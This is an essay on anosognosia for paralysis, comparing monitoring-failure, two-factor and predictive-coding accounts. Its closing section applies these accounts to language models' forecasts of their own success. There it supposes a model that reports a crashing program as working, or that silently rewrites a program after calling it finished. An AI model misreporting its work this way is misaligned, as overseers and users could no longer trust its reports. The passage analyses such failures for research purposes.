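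Levine's theory also implies that anosognosia should be more common in patients with more deficits, because each deficit removes a way of discovering the paralysis. At three days, 14 of 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe loss of position sense had anosognosia, compared with 8 of 16 who had only one of these and 2 of 14 who had neither. (These counts seem to include milder cases than the 32% figure does.) Large strokes could produce the same pattern, because they cause more of every deficit. However, lesion size was not reliably related to anosognosia until one week, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

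Levine's theory does not specify which cognitive impairments prevent discovery. Marcel and colleagues thought that their study of 64 patients, *Anosognosia for plegia*, refuted the theory, since no single factor or combination of factors accounted for every patient. Vuilleumier (2004), in *Anosognosia: the neurology of beliefs and uncertainties*, replied that Levine had never required the same combination in every patient. This reply is fair, but a theory that allows a different combination in each patient is very hard to refute.

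Vuilleumier's somewhat more specific scheme divides a judgement about one's abilities into appreciation, belief and check. Appreciation is how it feels to use the arm. Belief covers the expectations people fall back on when that feeling is unclear. Checking is what they do to find out, such as looking at the arm or trying again. A patient with faulty appreciation could still discover the paralysis by checking, but one who never checks might keep the old belief by default until an examiner made them try to use the arm.

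The scheme splits the second factor into two parts and adds a role for emotion. Vuilleumier suggests that doubt or surprise normally prompts people to check, and that patients with anosognosia lack this prompt. In that respect they would be the opposite of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who check too much. Nurses in Vocat and colleagues' study rated anosognosic patients as less worried, less interested in their care and more passive at three days. But anosognosia could equally be the cause of this, since people who think their arm is fine have less reason to worry about it.

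### The riddle experiment

All these theories require a fault in how patients handle evidence, but a test that involves the paralysed arm cannot easily isolate one. If a patient tries to move the arm and still claims to be able to, the brain may never have registered the failure. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, therefore used a word-guessing game to compare anosognosic patients with brain-damaged patients who were aware of their deficits and with healthy people. Participants received a series of increasingly informative clues to a target word. After each clue, they guessed the word and rated their confidence.

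In an invented example, the first clue is that people keep the object in a case. "Glasses" would be a reasonable guess, but the player shouldn't be very sure of it. If the next clue is that the object has strings, the player should drop "glasses" and perhaps try "violin".

The anosognosic patients were abnormally confident when the clues were too weak to determine the answer. They often kept their answer when a new clue contradicted it. General problems with reasoning or memory did not account for this, and every patient found the right word after the final clue, which gave the answer away.

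Guessing words involves no efference copy and no feedback from a paralysed limb, so a broken motor comparator can't explain the result. Patients also have no obvious emotional reason to cling to a wrong answer in a game. The experiment is therefore the most direct evidence that anosognosic patients have a problem revising beliefs, including beliefs unrelated to their own bodies. It does not show that this problem causes the anosognosia, since the same stroke could have produced both.

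It is also unclear whether the patients revised their beliefs abnormally or were initially too sure of them. Suppose one player is 95% sure of an answer (odds of 19 to 1) and another is 60% sure (1.5 to 1). A new clue then favours a different word by 5 to 1. If both update perfectly, their odds fall to 3.8 to 1 and 0.3 to 1, so only the second player should drop the answer. Overconfidence on weak clues could therefore produce the stubbornness without any fault in updating. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how far confidence moves in people who start out equally confident.

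The success after the final clue also needs explaining, because a doctor's demonstration that an arm is paralysed seems to give the answer away too. Perhaps the first factor weakens the demonstration and nothing comparable weakens the clue. Or a lifelong belief about one's arm may be much harder to give up than a guess made a minute ago.

### Normal predictions outside movement

Vocat and colleagues (2010) found evidence to the contrary, as anosognosia was unrelated to patients' estimates of a non-motor skill. Patients estimated how many animals they could name in a minute, and how many words beginning with M, at the same three points as they rated their everyday actions. Three days after the stroke, they overestimated by an average of about four words before the task and about two just after it. All the correlations between errors in these estimates and anosognosia were between −0.17 and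 0.17.

The study offers two explanations. People may monitor movement and verbal performance separately, as one would expect from a theory with several comparators. Alternatively, fixed beliefs may matter more for familiar actions. Most people have opened bottles all their lives, but few have named animals against the clock, so most have no old belief about that task to persist. The second explanation would fit the belief-updating account, except that the answers in the riddle experiment were not old beliefs either.

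The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who has just named a dozen animals knows roughly how many they named, and this evidence is about as clear as the final clue in the riddle experiment, which every patient used correctly. The word-naming task did not give patients a series of ambiguous hints that gradually made their first answer less likely. This difference could reconcile the riddle results with the estimates patients made after naming words, but it does not explain why anosognosic patients' estimates beforehand were no worse than other people's, even though the patients in the riddle experiment were overconfident from the start.

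Marcel and colleagues' study doesn't resolve the disagreement. Their patients also predicted how they would do on word-naming and memory tasks and revised the predictions afterwards. Patients with left-hemisphere damage lowered their estimates, while those with right-hemisphere damage adjusted less. But as Vuilleumier points out, Marcel and colleagues did not report whether the right-hemisphere patients who failed to adjust were the ones with anosognosia.

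Slow updating may be common after right-hemisphere damage rather than specific to anosognosia. *Statistical Learning as a Tool for Rehabilitation in Spatial Neglect* describes an experiment in which 12 people with such damage looked at a series of pictures that gradually changed from one object into another, such as a swan into a cat. They kept reporting the first object longer than healthy people did, although they could identify the first and last pictures. The riddle experiment is some evidence against this possibility, because its anosognosic patients did worse than other brain-damaged patients, but nobody seems to have repeated it on a large scale.

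### What is the second factor?

In 2010, Coltheart and his colleagues used Bayes' theorem to say where the second factor acts in Capgras. Let S be the belief that the woman is a stranger, W the belief that she is the patient's wife, and E the missing response to her face. Then

P(S|E) / P(W|E) = [P(S) / P(W)] × [P(E|S) / P(E|W)].

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under S than under W. They proposed starting odds of 1 to 100 for the stranger and evidence that favours the stranger by 1,000 to 1. This gives 10 to 1 for the stranger, so even a healthy reasoner would adopt the belief. The fault comes later, when friends and relatives say that she really is the wife and the patient doesn't change his mind.

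McKay objected in 2012 that these starting odds are absurdly high. They imply that a husband should expect to meet an impostor about once every hundred times he sees his wife. With starting odds of one in a million, the same evidence would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 against an impostor. McKay therefore argues that the fault occurs when the patient adopts the belief. The patient gives too much weight to how well an idea fits the evidence and too little to how likely it was beforehand. On this view, no extra fault is needed to explain why the belief persists, since an impostor who looks exactly like the wife would fool the relatives too.

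Davies and Egan (2013) suggested that belief systems are normally divided into compartments. Even a healthy person might adopt a strange idea in one compartment without comparing it with everything else they know. The comparison should come later, but it fails in patients with impaired working memory or executive function.

Nie thinks these proposals are compatible because each could describe damage to a different part of one belief-evaluation system, but they do not fit anosognosia equally well. A patient who gave too little weight to prior beliefs should find it easier to stop believing that the arm works once falls and doctors' reports counted against it. McKay's explanation of persistence does not carry over either, because if the arm worked, doctors would have no reason to report a paralysis. Explaining anosognosia requires a fault that acts while the belief persists, as the other two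 proposals suggest.

A strong prior belief could still explain why the false belief lasts for the first few hours. Suppose a patient starts with odds of a million to one that the arm works, and each mishap or remark is 20 times more likely if it is paralysed. Five independent pieces of evidence would favour paralysis by 3.2 million (20⁵) to one, so the odds would become about 3 to 1 that the arm is paralysed. These numbers are invented, but a patient who still believes the arm works after weeks of such evidence must be forgetting it, failing to apply it or giving it very little weight. Predictive-coding theorists describe the last possibility in terms of precision.

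Coltheart and Davies (2021), in *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief*, locate the failure more exactly. They divide the path from an unexpected observation to a new belief into eight steps and place the fault at the seventh, where people consider a hypothesis's predictions in light of the evidence. This does not explain why the step fails, and Langer and Bogousslavsky still ask what process makes a hypothesis so hard to reject.

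Evidence about the cause is mixed. According to Nie, a 2009 review by Aimola Davies and Davies linked anosognosia to impaired executive function or working memory. But Vocat and colleagues found no relationship between anosognosia and memory span, verbal fluency or mental flexibility. They did find that it was related to disorientation and, at one week, to poor recall of three words after five minutes. Patients whose anosognosia persisted to one week also tended to have damage to the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, and the researchers speculate that these patients may forget their failed movements. Such forgetting would be consistent with the behavior of Willanger's eleven patients, whose admissions did not last.

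Poor error detection is another candidate for the second factor. If it is the right one, the two-factor account would contrast less clearly with the monitoring-failure account, because the patient would have two monitoring faults, one specific to movement and one more general.

### Does Corlett's critique apply to anosognosia?

In 2019, Philip Corlett published a critique of the two-factor theory, aimed mainly at its account of Capgras. According to Ryan McKay's reply, *Measles, magic and misidentifications* (2019), the critique centres on two challenges based on a 1994 paper about four brain-damaged patients, whom two-factor theorists often cite in support of that account. McKay answers that earlier work had dealt with one challenge and that Corlett overstated the other. The argument about anosognosia rests on stroke patients who have lost sensation, or feel illusory movements, and still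 know that they are paralysed, so it does not depend on those four patients.

Corlett's objections to the theory's logic are more relevant. He argued that its supporters would need a Capgras patient with faulty belief evaluation and normal perception to show that the two factors are independent. But such a patient would also refute the theory, because one factor would have been enough to cause the delusion. Nie (2019), in *Continuing commentary*, replies that the theory needs only people who have the first impairment without the delusion, not the patient Corlett describes.

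For anosognosia, patients like the one Corlett described may already exist. NS and Willanger's eleven patients noticed that they could not move properly, but this knowledge faded. Perhaps they had some other first impairment that nobody measured. Or perhaps the second factor is sometimes enough, because a belief that was true until recently needs no abnormal experience to sustain it. In that case the two-factor theory would be wrong to require both factors in every patient, but these patients would be stronger evidence against the monitoring-failure account, because they did detect the failure.

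Corlett was also puzzled that a second factor supposed to apply to beliefs in general should be a module, a system specialised for one kind of task. Nie answers that Coltheart never called belief evaluation a module. This resolves the puzzle, but a general fault should affect more than one area, and the normal word-naming estimates are hard to reconcile with that. The best defence is Coltheart and colleagues' view that belief evaluation is impaired rather than abolished. A weakened system might still reject most false beliefs and fail only where a first factor has removed some of the evidence.

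The last objection is that the theory lets information flow only from perception to belief, whereas beliefs also affect what people perceive. Nie denies that the theory implies this. Expectation's effect on perception may matter in anosognosia, since Fotopoulou's patients tended to report that a motionless rubber hand had moved when they had intended to move it. If an expectation can alter the experience that should have corrected it, the two factors need not have separate causes. A single fault in how the brain weighs expectations against evidence could leave a patient both unaware of the failed movement and convinced that the arm still works.

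## The predictive-coding account, in which errors are registered but given little weight

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and uses its errors to correct its beliefs, giving less weight to evidence it treats as unreliable. When a patient tries to move a paralysed arm, the brain may therefore register the failure but treat the evidence as too unreliable to change the belief that the arm works.

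A prior belief is what the brain assumes before new evidence arrives, such as that the left arm can move. The prediction error is the difference between the evidence and what the prior belief predicted. It extends the comparator's mismatch signal from movement to everything the brain predicts. Precision, the inverse of uncertainty, determines how much the error changes the belief. A shape glimpsed in the dark should change a belief less than the same shape seen in daylight. The technical review *Predictive Coding* (2021) explains that precision multiplies the error. In some versions of the theory, the brain also learns a source's precision from how much its errors vary, and gives less weight to erratic sources.

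If the evidence disappears altogether, nothing corrects the predictions. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018) explains phantom limbs this way, since no signal from a missing arm can contradict the belief that it is there. The same may be true of the elaborate hallucinations some people have after losing their sight to eye disease.

On this account, the brain does this at many levels at once. Lower levels deal with details that change quickly, and higher levels with more general things that change slowly, much as a reader recognises letters, then words, then sentences. Each level sends predictions to the level below and receives errors from it. A belief about what the arm did a second ago would belong to a low level, and the belief that one is able-bodied to a much higher one.

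### The update rule

For a belief that can be written as a number, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it, Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule:

revised belief = prior + gain × (evidence − prior)

gain = evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)

Suppose a patient rates her ability to put on a pair of gloves at 8 out of 10. She tries, fails and rates the attempt at 1, so the error is 1 − 8 = −7. If she is equally confident in both ratings, the gain is 0.5 and her revised forecast is 8 − 3.5 = 4.5. If her confidence is 5 in the first rating and 1 in the second, the gain is 1/6 and her revised forecast is about 6.8. She registers the same failure in both cases, but in the latter case she still thinks she can put on gloves fairly well.

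A low gain, like a strong prior, only delays the correction. Suppose the more stubborn patient fails 20 times and rates every attempt at 1, with the same low confidence. If each attempt adds its precision to that of her belief, her belief should fall to (5 × 8 + 20 × 1) / 25 = 2.4. Explaining anosognosia that lasts for months would still require forgetting or a weight very close to zero.

The simple rule also does not easily explain awareness that appears during an attempt and then fades, as it did in NS and in Willanger's eleven patients. A revised belief becomes the next prior, so it should not revert without new evidence. The hierarchy could explain the fading if the failure corrects a low-level belief about this attempt, but too little of the error reaches the higher-level belief about what the arm can do. The patient would then answer from the higher-level belief when someone later asks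 whether she can raise her arm.

An error with zero precision affects beliefs no more than a missing error would, so in that extreme case the theory is hard to tell apart from the monitoring-failure account. Predictive-coding theorists also disagree about where the fault lies. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* lists low sensory precision as a cause of anosognosia. *The adamant adherence to a prior belief*, which extends the idea to anorexia nervosa, instead describes damage to the process that generates the error. To tell an underweighted error from a missing one, researchers need some sign that the patient registered the failure, such as an admission that the attempt did not work.

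### Fotopoulou's unified theory

Fotopoulou's 2014 paper *Time to get rid of the 'Modular' in neuropsychology* used predictive coding to unify the existing explanations of anosognosia. Berti's comparator already checks a prediction against feedback, but only for movement. Fotopoulou proposed that a similar comparison takes place at every level, from the feeling of having moved to the conviction "Of course, I can walk". On this account, anosognosia results when expectations too easily outweigh the feedback that contradicts them.

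Fotopoulou suggests five ways in which this could happen. Paralysis itself stops patients from testing their beliefs by moving the limb, but this can't be enough, since most paralysed patients know they are paralysed. Error signals from the left side of the body may be weak or absent, including the emotional signals that would normally make a failure feel alarming. Damage to the limbic system, which supports emotion and memory, may prevent patients from learning from errors. Loss of dopamine in circuits connecting the frontal lobes to the striatum, deep in the brain, may disturb how the brain sets precision. And some patients may have held unusually firm beliefs about themselves before the stroke.

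Fotopoulou's theory includes monitoring failure as one possible cause, because it allows for the weak or absent error signals that comparator theorists propose. The disruptions in the theory all act on the balance between expectation and evidence, so the effect of one depends on the state of the others. This distinguishes the theory from a two-factor theory with three more factors, which it may resemble. Fotopoulou objects that theories with several factors treat them as a "pure addition" of separate deficits.

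Fotopoulou gives no numbers, but the update rule can illustrate the difference with four hypothetical people who each forecast 8 and then rate their attempt at 1.

| Person | Prior precision | Evidence precision | Gain | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| Weak evidence | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| Firm prior | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| Both | 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 7.6 |

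Either abnormality alone still allows a partial correction, but the two together almost eliminate it. A sufficiently severe abnormality of either kind could have the same effect, so no particular deficit has to be present in every patient. Patients who have neglect but not anosognosia show that neglect is not sufficient for anosognosia, but it could still cause anosognosia in someone whose prior is already firm.

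The table also shows that the person with weak evidence and the person with a firm prior give the same answer. This is a weakness of the account, because an examiner who hears "6.6" can't tell which fault is responsible without an independent measure of at least one of the precisions.

The theory implies that therapists should help patients attend to the evidence of their paralysis instead of arguing with the belief. The video that restored one patient's awareness may have worked this way, by providing the error through a different route. Fotopoulou calls the model speculative and says it needs proper computational modelling and experimental tests.

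### Awareness during an attempt

If patients can register a failure, their awareness should improve when they try to do something impossible. D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested this in eight patients with anosognosia and eight who knew they were paralysed. The anosognosic patients were on average about two months past their stroke, and all knew where they were and what day it was. One claimed that his completely paralysed arm moved less than the other because of pain, and said he was sure he could light a fire.

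The researchers chose 20 everyday actions that need both hands or the whole body, so they are impossible with one side paralysed. Half were potentially dangerous, such as going down stairs or cutting one's nails with scissors. Patients judged their ability in an interview, then just before and during each attempt, and again after failing. A "no" scored 0, and patients who said yes rated their ability on a 10-point scale.

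The anosognosic patients became more aware while attempting the actions, and more aware still when the actions were dangerous. It is hard to see why danger would make a broken comparator work, but it could make an error seem more important and so increase its weight. A simpler possibility is that the patients were being cautious, since someone may decline to use sharp scissors without having learned anything about their arm.

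Vocat and colleagues had found that, about a week after the stroke, attempts corrected hardly any patients. D'Imperio and colleagues may have found more of an effect because they also asked during the attempt, when the failure is hardest to overlook. With eight patients, chance could also explain some of the difference.

The patients answered the same question, "Can you do it?", at every stage of the experiment, so a low rating after the failure could be either a report on the attempt that had just ended or a new forecast. The belief-updating account depends on distinguishing the two.

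### Three estimates of the same action

In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2021) asked for the two judgements separately. They recruited 26 patients from seven London stroke wards who had had a right-hemisphere stroke less than four months earlier. Eleven had anosognosia and fifteen were aware of their paralysis.

Each patient sat at a table with a pair of gloves, a knife and fork, or a shirt to button, all of which people normally use with both hands. The patient first estimated, from 0 to 10, how well they could do the action in their current state. They then had up to a minute to try it. Afterward, they estimated how well they had done and, without a break, how well they could do it now that they had tried. They also rated their confidence in each estimate from 0 to 5. Nobody could do any of the actions, so the accurate estimate was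 always 0.

Kirsch and colleagues placed the object 30 centimetres to the left or right of the patient's midline. After a rest of at least 20 minutes, each patient repeated the procedure with a different object on the other side. Because neglect is common in anosognosia, the researchers expected failures on the left to be harder to notice and to have less effect on beliefs.

The anosognosic patients' first forecasts were much higher than the aware patients' (P < 0.001), wherever the object was. Most then recognised that they had failed, and their retrospective estimates were well below their forecasts (P = 0.002). Contrary to the researchers' expectation, they recognised failures on the left about as well as failures on the right.

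The sides differed only in the revised forecasts. When the object had been on the right, most patients' new forecasts stayed close to their retrospective estimates, and only three patients raised them. When it had been on the left, most patients' forecasts rose again towards what they had believed before trying, and only three patients kept to their retrospective estimates. The interaction between side and type of estimate was narrowly significant (P = 0.040).

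One patient claimed to know how to put on gloves, explained "I just could not do it now", and said that it would be no problem at home. This patient had noticed the failure but did not treat it as evidence about their ability outside the hospital test. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the group's results, because patients gave their new forecasts immediately after estimating how well they had done.

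The weight given to such a failure may not be too low, though. If the gloves really had been an awkward pair, a sensible person would blame them and keep the general belief. The fault may lie in how readily patients accept an excuse. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, patients confronted with their paralysis often blame an ailment that they have or once had, which makes the excuse fairly credible. The simple update rule does not account for excuses. A fuller model would have to attribute part of each error to the arm and part to the circumstances.

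A defender of the comparator account can also point out that a patient can see unworn gloves on the table without a motor comparator. The patients registered that the task had failed but may not have registered that the left arm had failed to move. If so, the motor signal could still be missing, and the patients were reasoning from the outcome. The results do rule out the idea that patients deny their paralysis only because they never notice any failure.

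### What the two models added

Kirsch and colleagues next asked whether the patients' revised forecasts followed the update rule. This required a value for precision, which nobody can measure directly, so they tried two substitutes.

The confidence-weighted model used the patients' own confidence ratings. Its gain was their confidence in the retrospective estimate divided by the sum of their confidence in that estimate and their confidence in the first forecast, as in the gloves example. The neglect-weighted model left out confidence and used a gain of 1 / (1 + neglect score). The score ran from 0 (no bias) to 100 (the greatest possible bias) and came from two standard paper tests, in which patients crossed out lines and marked the midpoints of lines.

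These formulas make very different predictions. With a forecast of 8 and a retrospective estimate of 1, a patient with a neglect score of 0 has a gain of 1 and should revise the forecast to 1. A score of just 10 reduces the gain to 1/11, for a revised forecast of about 7.4. The model therefore predicts that anyone with more than slight neglect will go back to nearly the first forecast.

The team subtracted each model's prediction from the patient's actual revised forecast and tested whether the average error differed from zero. They also calculated Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data fit a systematic error with how well they fit none. A value of 1 favours neither, and researchers usually treat values between about 1/3 and 3 as weak evidence.

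| Side of the object | Model | P value | Bayes factor for a systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confidence-weighted | 0.383 | 0.34 |
| Right | Neglect-weighted | 0.169 | 0.94 |
| Left | Confidence-weighted | 0.042 | 1.80 |
| Left | Neglect-weighted | 0.674 | 0.46 |

Only the confidence-weighted model on the left missed by a statistically significant amount, predicting lower forecasts than the patients gave. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that neglect is the better stand-in for precision on the left. They had predicted this in advance, but all four Bayes factors are weak, and one P value of 0.042 in four tests is not very surprising. An average error near zero can also hide large errors in opposite directions.

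A direct comparison of the two models' errors on the left looks more convincing (P = 0.008, Bayes factor 7), but it may show only that their predictions differ, not which model is right. If the errors kept their signs, as the tests against zero require, subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels out the patient's actual forecast and leaves only the difference between the two predictions.

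The neglect score alone also can't explain why the side of the table mattered, because each patient has one score and therefore the same gain on both sides. Neglect seems to change how patients treat evidence on both sides, which gives some reason to doubt that it reduces precision only on the left. *Deficits of hierarchical predictive coding in left spatial neglect* describes exaggerated reactions to new visual events on the right and altered brain responses to sounds there.

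The anosognosic patients also seemed less confident in their retrospective estimates than the aware patients, as one would expect if they regarded the evidence of failure as unreliable. But confidence ratings may not measure the precision that the brain uses, which Kirsch and colleagues take to be outside awareness.

The study's more basic limits are its small size and its single attempt per side. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the interaction comes from only ten anosognosic patients, so one or two different answers could have changed it. Each patient used a different object on each side, so an easier-looking object could have affected an individual's answers, although the researchers randomised the objects as far as they could. The finding that most patients noticed their failure is much more secure than the finding about left and right, and the modelling is the least secure part.

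### Disconnected networks

If anosognosia comes from a poor balance between levels of the brain, damage to the connections between regions should matter as well as damage to the regions themselves. Kirsch and colleagues' scans tentatively support this. High revised forecasts on the left were associated with damage to the insula and to a tract that connects the parietal and frontal lobes. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had too few patients (26) to correct strictly for the many places they tested.

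In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), Pacella, Foulon and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 paralysed patients without it. They overlaid each patient's lesion on maps of the connections in healthy brains to estimate which connections the stroke had cut. They adjusted for lesion size, neglect, memory span and the severity of the paralysis, among other factors.

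Three systems stood out: a premotor loop that helps to plan and monitor movement, the limbic system, and the ventral attention network, which redirects attention to important events. Damage to any one of them could not fully explain the syndrome. The best statistical model combined all the disconnected tracts with direct damage to the insula, the striatum and the front of the temporal lobe. Pacella and colleagues propose that the syndrome arises only when faulty motor monitoring combines with problems in judging importance and updating beliefs.

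Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, reached a similar conclusion with weaker data. They traced the lesions of 28 anosognosic patients from pictures in published papers and compared them with scans of 35 other stroke patients. No region was more often damaged in the anosognosic group, but that group's lesions disconnected a wider set of networks, including the ventral attention network. The published pictures often showed only a few brain slices, so the tracings probably underestimated the lesions. Neglect was also much more common in the anosognosic group (22 of 28, compared with 12 of 35), and the researchers lacked the data to adjust for it.

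Comparisons with people unaware of being blind suggest that some of the damage is specific to one ability and some is shared. Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that visual and motor anosognosia each involve damage to regions for the affected ability, and that both involve disconnection within frontal and parietal regions that support movement, attention and the combining of the senses. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (2023) analysed 267 lesions from people with vision loss or weakness, including both those who were aware of their impairment and those who were not. The medical news site ReachMD reports that the network common to both kinds of unawareness centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are associated with memory.

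This evidence makes it unlikely that anosognosia is purely a fault in a motor comparator, but it gives much less support to predictive coding in particular. A two-factor theorist would also expect damage to both a motor system and a separate system for evaluating beliefs, and the role of the hippocampus fits Vocat and colleagues' speculation that patients forget their failures. Pacella and colleagues also did not test whether patients with a disconnected attention network update beliefs poorly. They inferred this from what the network usually does. In 2014, Fotopoulou, a co-author of the study, had criticised earlier lesion studies for assigning functions to damaged regions without measuring those functions in the patients.

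### Can predictive coding explain any result?

A theory with adjustable weights at many levels may be able to fit whatever patients do. Low precision of the error would explain why a patient ignores a failure, low precision at a higher level would explain why a patient admits a failure and then forgets it, and increased precision would explain why danger makes a patient more aware. Each explanation is plausible, but none of them predicted what the patient would do.

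In *Unification by Fiat*, Litwin and Miłkowski (2020) warn that in predictive-coding theories generally, precision can become a "magic modulator", a free variable that theorists adjust to suit each explanation. They also argue that researchers confuse the technical meaning of precision with feelings of confidence or importance, without showing how one produces the other. And they accuse researchers of claiming support from data that are merely consistent with the theory.

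Litwin and Miłkowski take one of their examples from the rubber-hand illusion, in which healthy people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. A 2015 study compared nine models of how brain areas exchange signals during the illusion. The best-supported model had stronger signals going up from sensory areas, and the researchers interpreted this as support for predictive coding. Litwin and Miłkowski give similar predictive-coding explanations for models in which the stronger signals go down, or in both directions. They add that ordinary integration of sight and touch would explain the best-supported model more simply.

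According to the complete class theorem, any observed behaviour will look like optimal inference given some set of prior beliefs. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* treats this as an advantage, because it lets researchers describe very different patients in terms of their priors and then look for the biological basis of those priors. This is a reasonable defence of predictive coding as a way of describing patients, but if such a description always exists, finding one is no evidence that the patient's brain works that way.

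Litwin and Miłkowski consider the reply that young research programmes are always untidy, and that many researchers use predictive coding as a set of tools rather than a theory of the whole mind. They have some sympathy with this more modest use, but insist that the tools must still produce coherent explanations and that researchers should test those explanations against alternatives.

Kirsch and colleagues partly meet this standard, since they said beforehand which measure of precision should work on which side. They also predicted, wrongly, that patients would notice fewer failures on the left. They concluded that neglect affects the later step of forming a belief about the future from a noticed failure. That may well be true, but it shows how easily researchers can fit the framework to a failed prediction.

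A stricter test would fix the weights in advance. Researchers could estimate each patient's gain from a task unrelated to the arm, such as the word-guessing game in the riddle experiment, and use it to predict how far the patient will revise a forecast about putting on gloves. If the gain from one task did not predict revision in the other, a general fault in weighting evidence would look much less likely. The simple rule also requires the revised forecast to fall between the first forecast and the retrospective estimate, whatever the precisions. A patient who forecasts 8, rates the attempt at 1 and then forecasts 9 would break the rule.

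## What each account predicts for a language model

The update rule applies to language models with little change, because researchers can ask a model for a forecast, let it attempt the task and ask again. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly every part of the patients' version. The researchers offered each model nine programming jobs, one at a time. The model estimated its chance of success at each job, then accepted or declined it. An accepted job earned a notional dollar if the program worked and lost one if it did not, and the researchers told the model the result before the next offer.

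### From patient to model

| Part of the account | In a patient | In a language model | How to measure it in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | The predicted sight and feel of a raised arm | What the model expects its work to achieve | Its plan, or its forecast of success |
| Feedback | The sight and feel of a motionless arm | Test results, tool outputs, a user's correction | Read the transcript |
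| Mismatch signal | The comparator's output | An internal state that tracks the error | Read the model's activations and alter them |
| Belief | "I can raise my arm" | Its assessment of its own ability | Its stated estimate and its choices |
| Revision | The change between the first and the revised forecast | The same | The change in its next forecast |

The match is weakest for the expected result, because a comparator predicts feedback in detail, whereas a forecast of success is a single number. A model's expectation that a program will print 12 would be a closer counterpart. If the program prints 7, the output differs from what the model expected, whatever chance of success the model had given.

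The right amount of revision also differs between patients and models. A patient with a completely paralysed arm will fail every time, so the correct revised forecast is zero, but a model that fails one programming task may well solve the next. If the model's forecast of 0.9 rests on nine successes in ten earlier tasks, one more failure should lower it only to 9/11, or about 0.82. Only a run of failures on similar tasks can show that a model revises too little.

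A model's choices can disagree with its stated beliefs, much as some patients deny their paralysis but stay in bed. Over the nine jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, came to accept only about half the offers. This was the ideal rate, since the researchers had chosen jobs it had an even chance of being able to do. Its stated chances of success fell much less, so looking only at those would have missed most of what it had learned. Barkan and colleagues attribute the gap to risk aversion, because a cautious agent may turn down a bet it expects to win. But they estimated each model's caution from the same choices, so the choices could also reflect a lower estimate of success than the model stated.

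### Why a failure to revise is ambiguous

Suppose a model forecasts that it will solve nine of ten tasks, solves five, and then forecasts eight for the next ten. Its forecast has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. According to the update rule,

revision = gain × registered error

Both accounts can explain the same new forecast of 0.8. On the belief-updating account, the model registered all five failures, so its registered error was 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but it lowered its forecast by only a quarter of that error (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). On the monitoring-failure account, the model registered only two of the five failures and counted eight tasks as solved. Its registered error was then 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and it lowered its forecast by the full amount (1 × 0.1 = 0.1).

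Only an independent measure of the registered error can separate these cases. The easiest way to get one is to ask for a retrospective estimate before the new forecast, as Kirsch and colleagues did with patients. The gain is 0.25 if the model estimates that it solved five tasks, and 1 if it estimates eight. This works only if the model's answers reveal everything it has registered. Otherwise, the retrospective estimate understates the registered error and makes the gain look higher than it is.

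Theron (2026) separated monitoring from belief updating by changing the models' stated confidence in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the work so far was right remained between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then cut the solution off at that step, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with 10% than with 95%.

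These models can evidently respond to doubt once it is written down. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting the error, though the models could also have had an internal sign of the error that didn't affect their stated confidence. A model can also be very sensitive to doubt without being able to tell which steps deserve it. When Theron wrote 10% after a correct step, the models went on to solve between 3.5 and 18 percentage points fewer problems than with 95%.

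Measuring the gain also requires knowing how strong the evidence is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares how a model's confidence changes after advice of known accuracy with how an ideal Bayesian reasoner's would. When the researchers hid the model's first answer from it, advice against that answer moved its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, so the gain was too high rather than too low. Supporting advice moved its confidence by about as much as it should have. However, each piece of advice concerned a single answer, and a model might respond differently to evidence about its general ability.

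### Four places where the chain can break

Suppose a model writes a program that crashes, but reports that the program works or predicts that the next one will. The process that leads from a failure to a revised forecast could have gone wrong at any of four steps.

1. **No feedback arrives.** Nobody ran the program, or the software around the model dropped the error message. This belongs to the monitoring-failure account, in the version that Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed for patients.
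2. **No signal forms.** The error message is in the transcript, but no internal state marks the attempt as a failure. This also belongs to the monitoring-failure account, and resembles the broken comparator that Berti's group proposed.
3. **The signal is not read out.** The model's internal state differs between programs that work and programs that crash, but the model reports success either way.
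4. **The reported failure does not change the forecast.** The model admits the crash but is just as confident about the next program. This belongs to the belief-updating account.

The two accounts therefore make different predictions about a model that receives a plain list of its failures. If the model's only fault was in monitoring, its forecasts of success should fall about as far as the list warrants. If the fault is in updating, the model should repeat the list accurately but still forecast success.

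Readout failure fits neither account neatly. A signal exists, contrary to the monitoring-failure account. The model might also have acted on that signal and changed everything except its report, contrary to the belief-updating account. For instance, it might call a program finished and then rewrite it without saying so. Patient GG, who corrected his reaches without reporting any error, is similarly hard to place.

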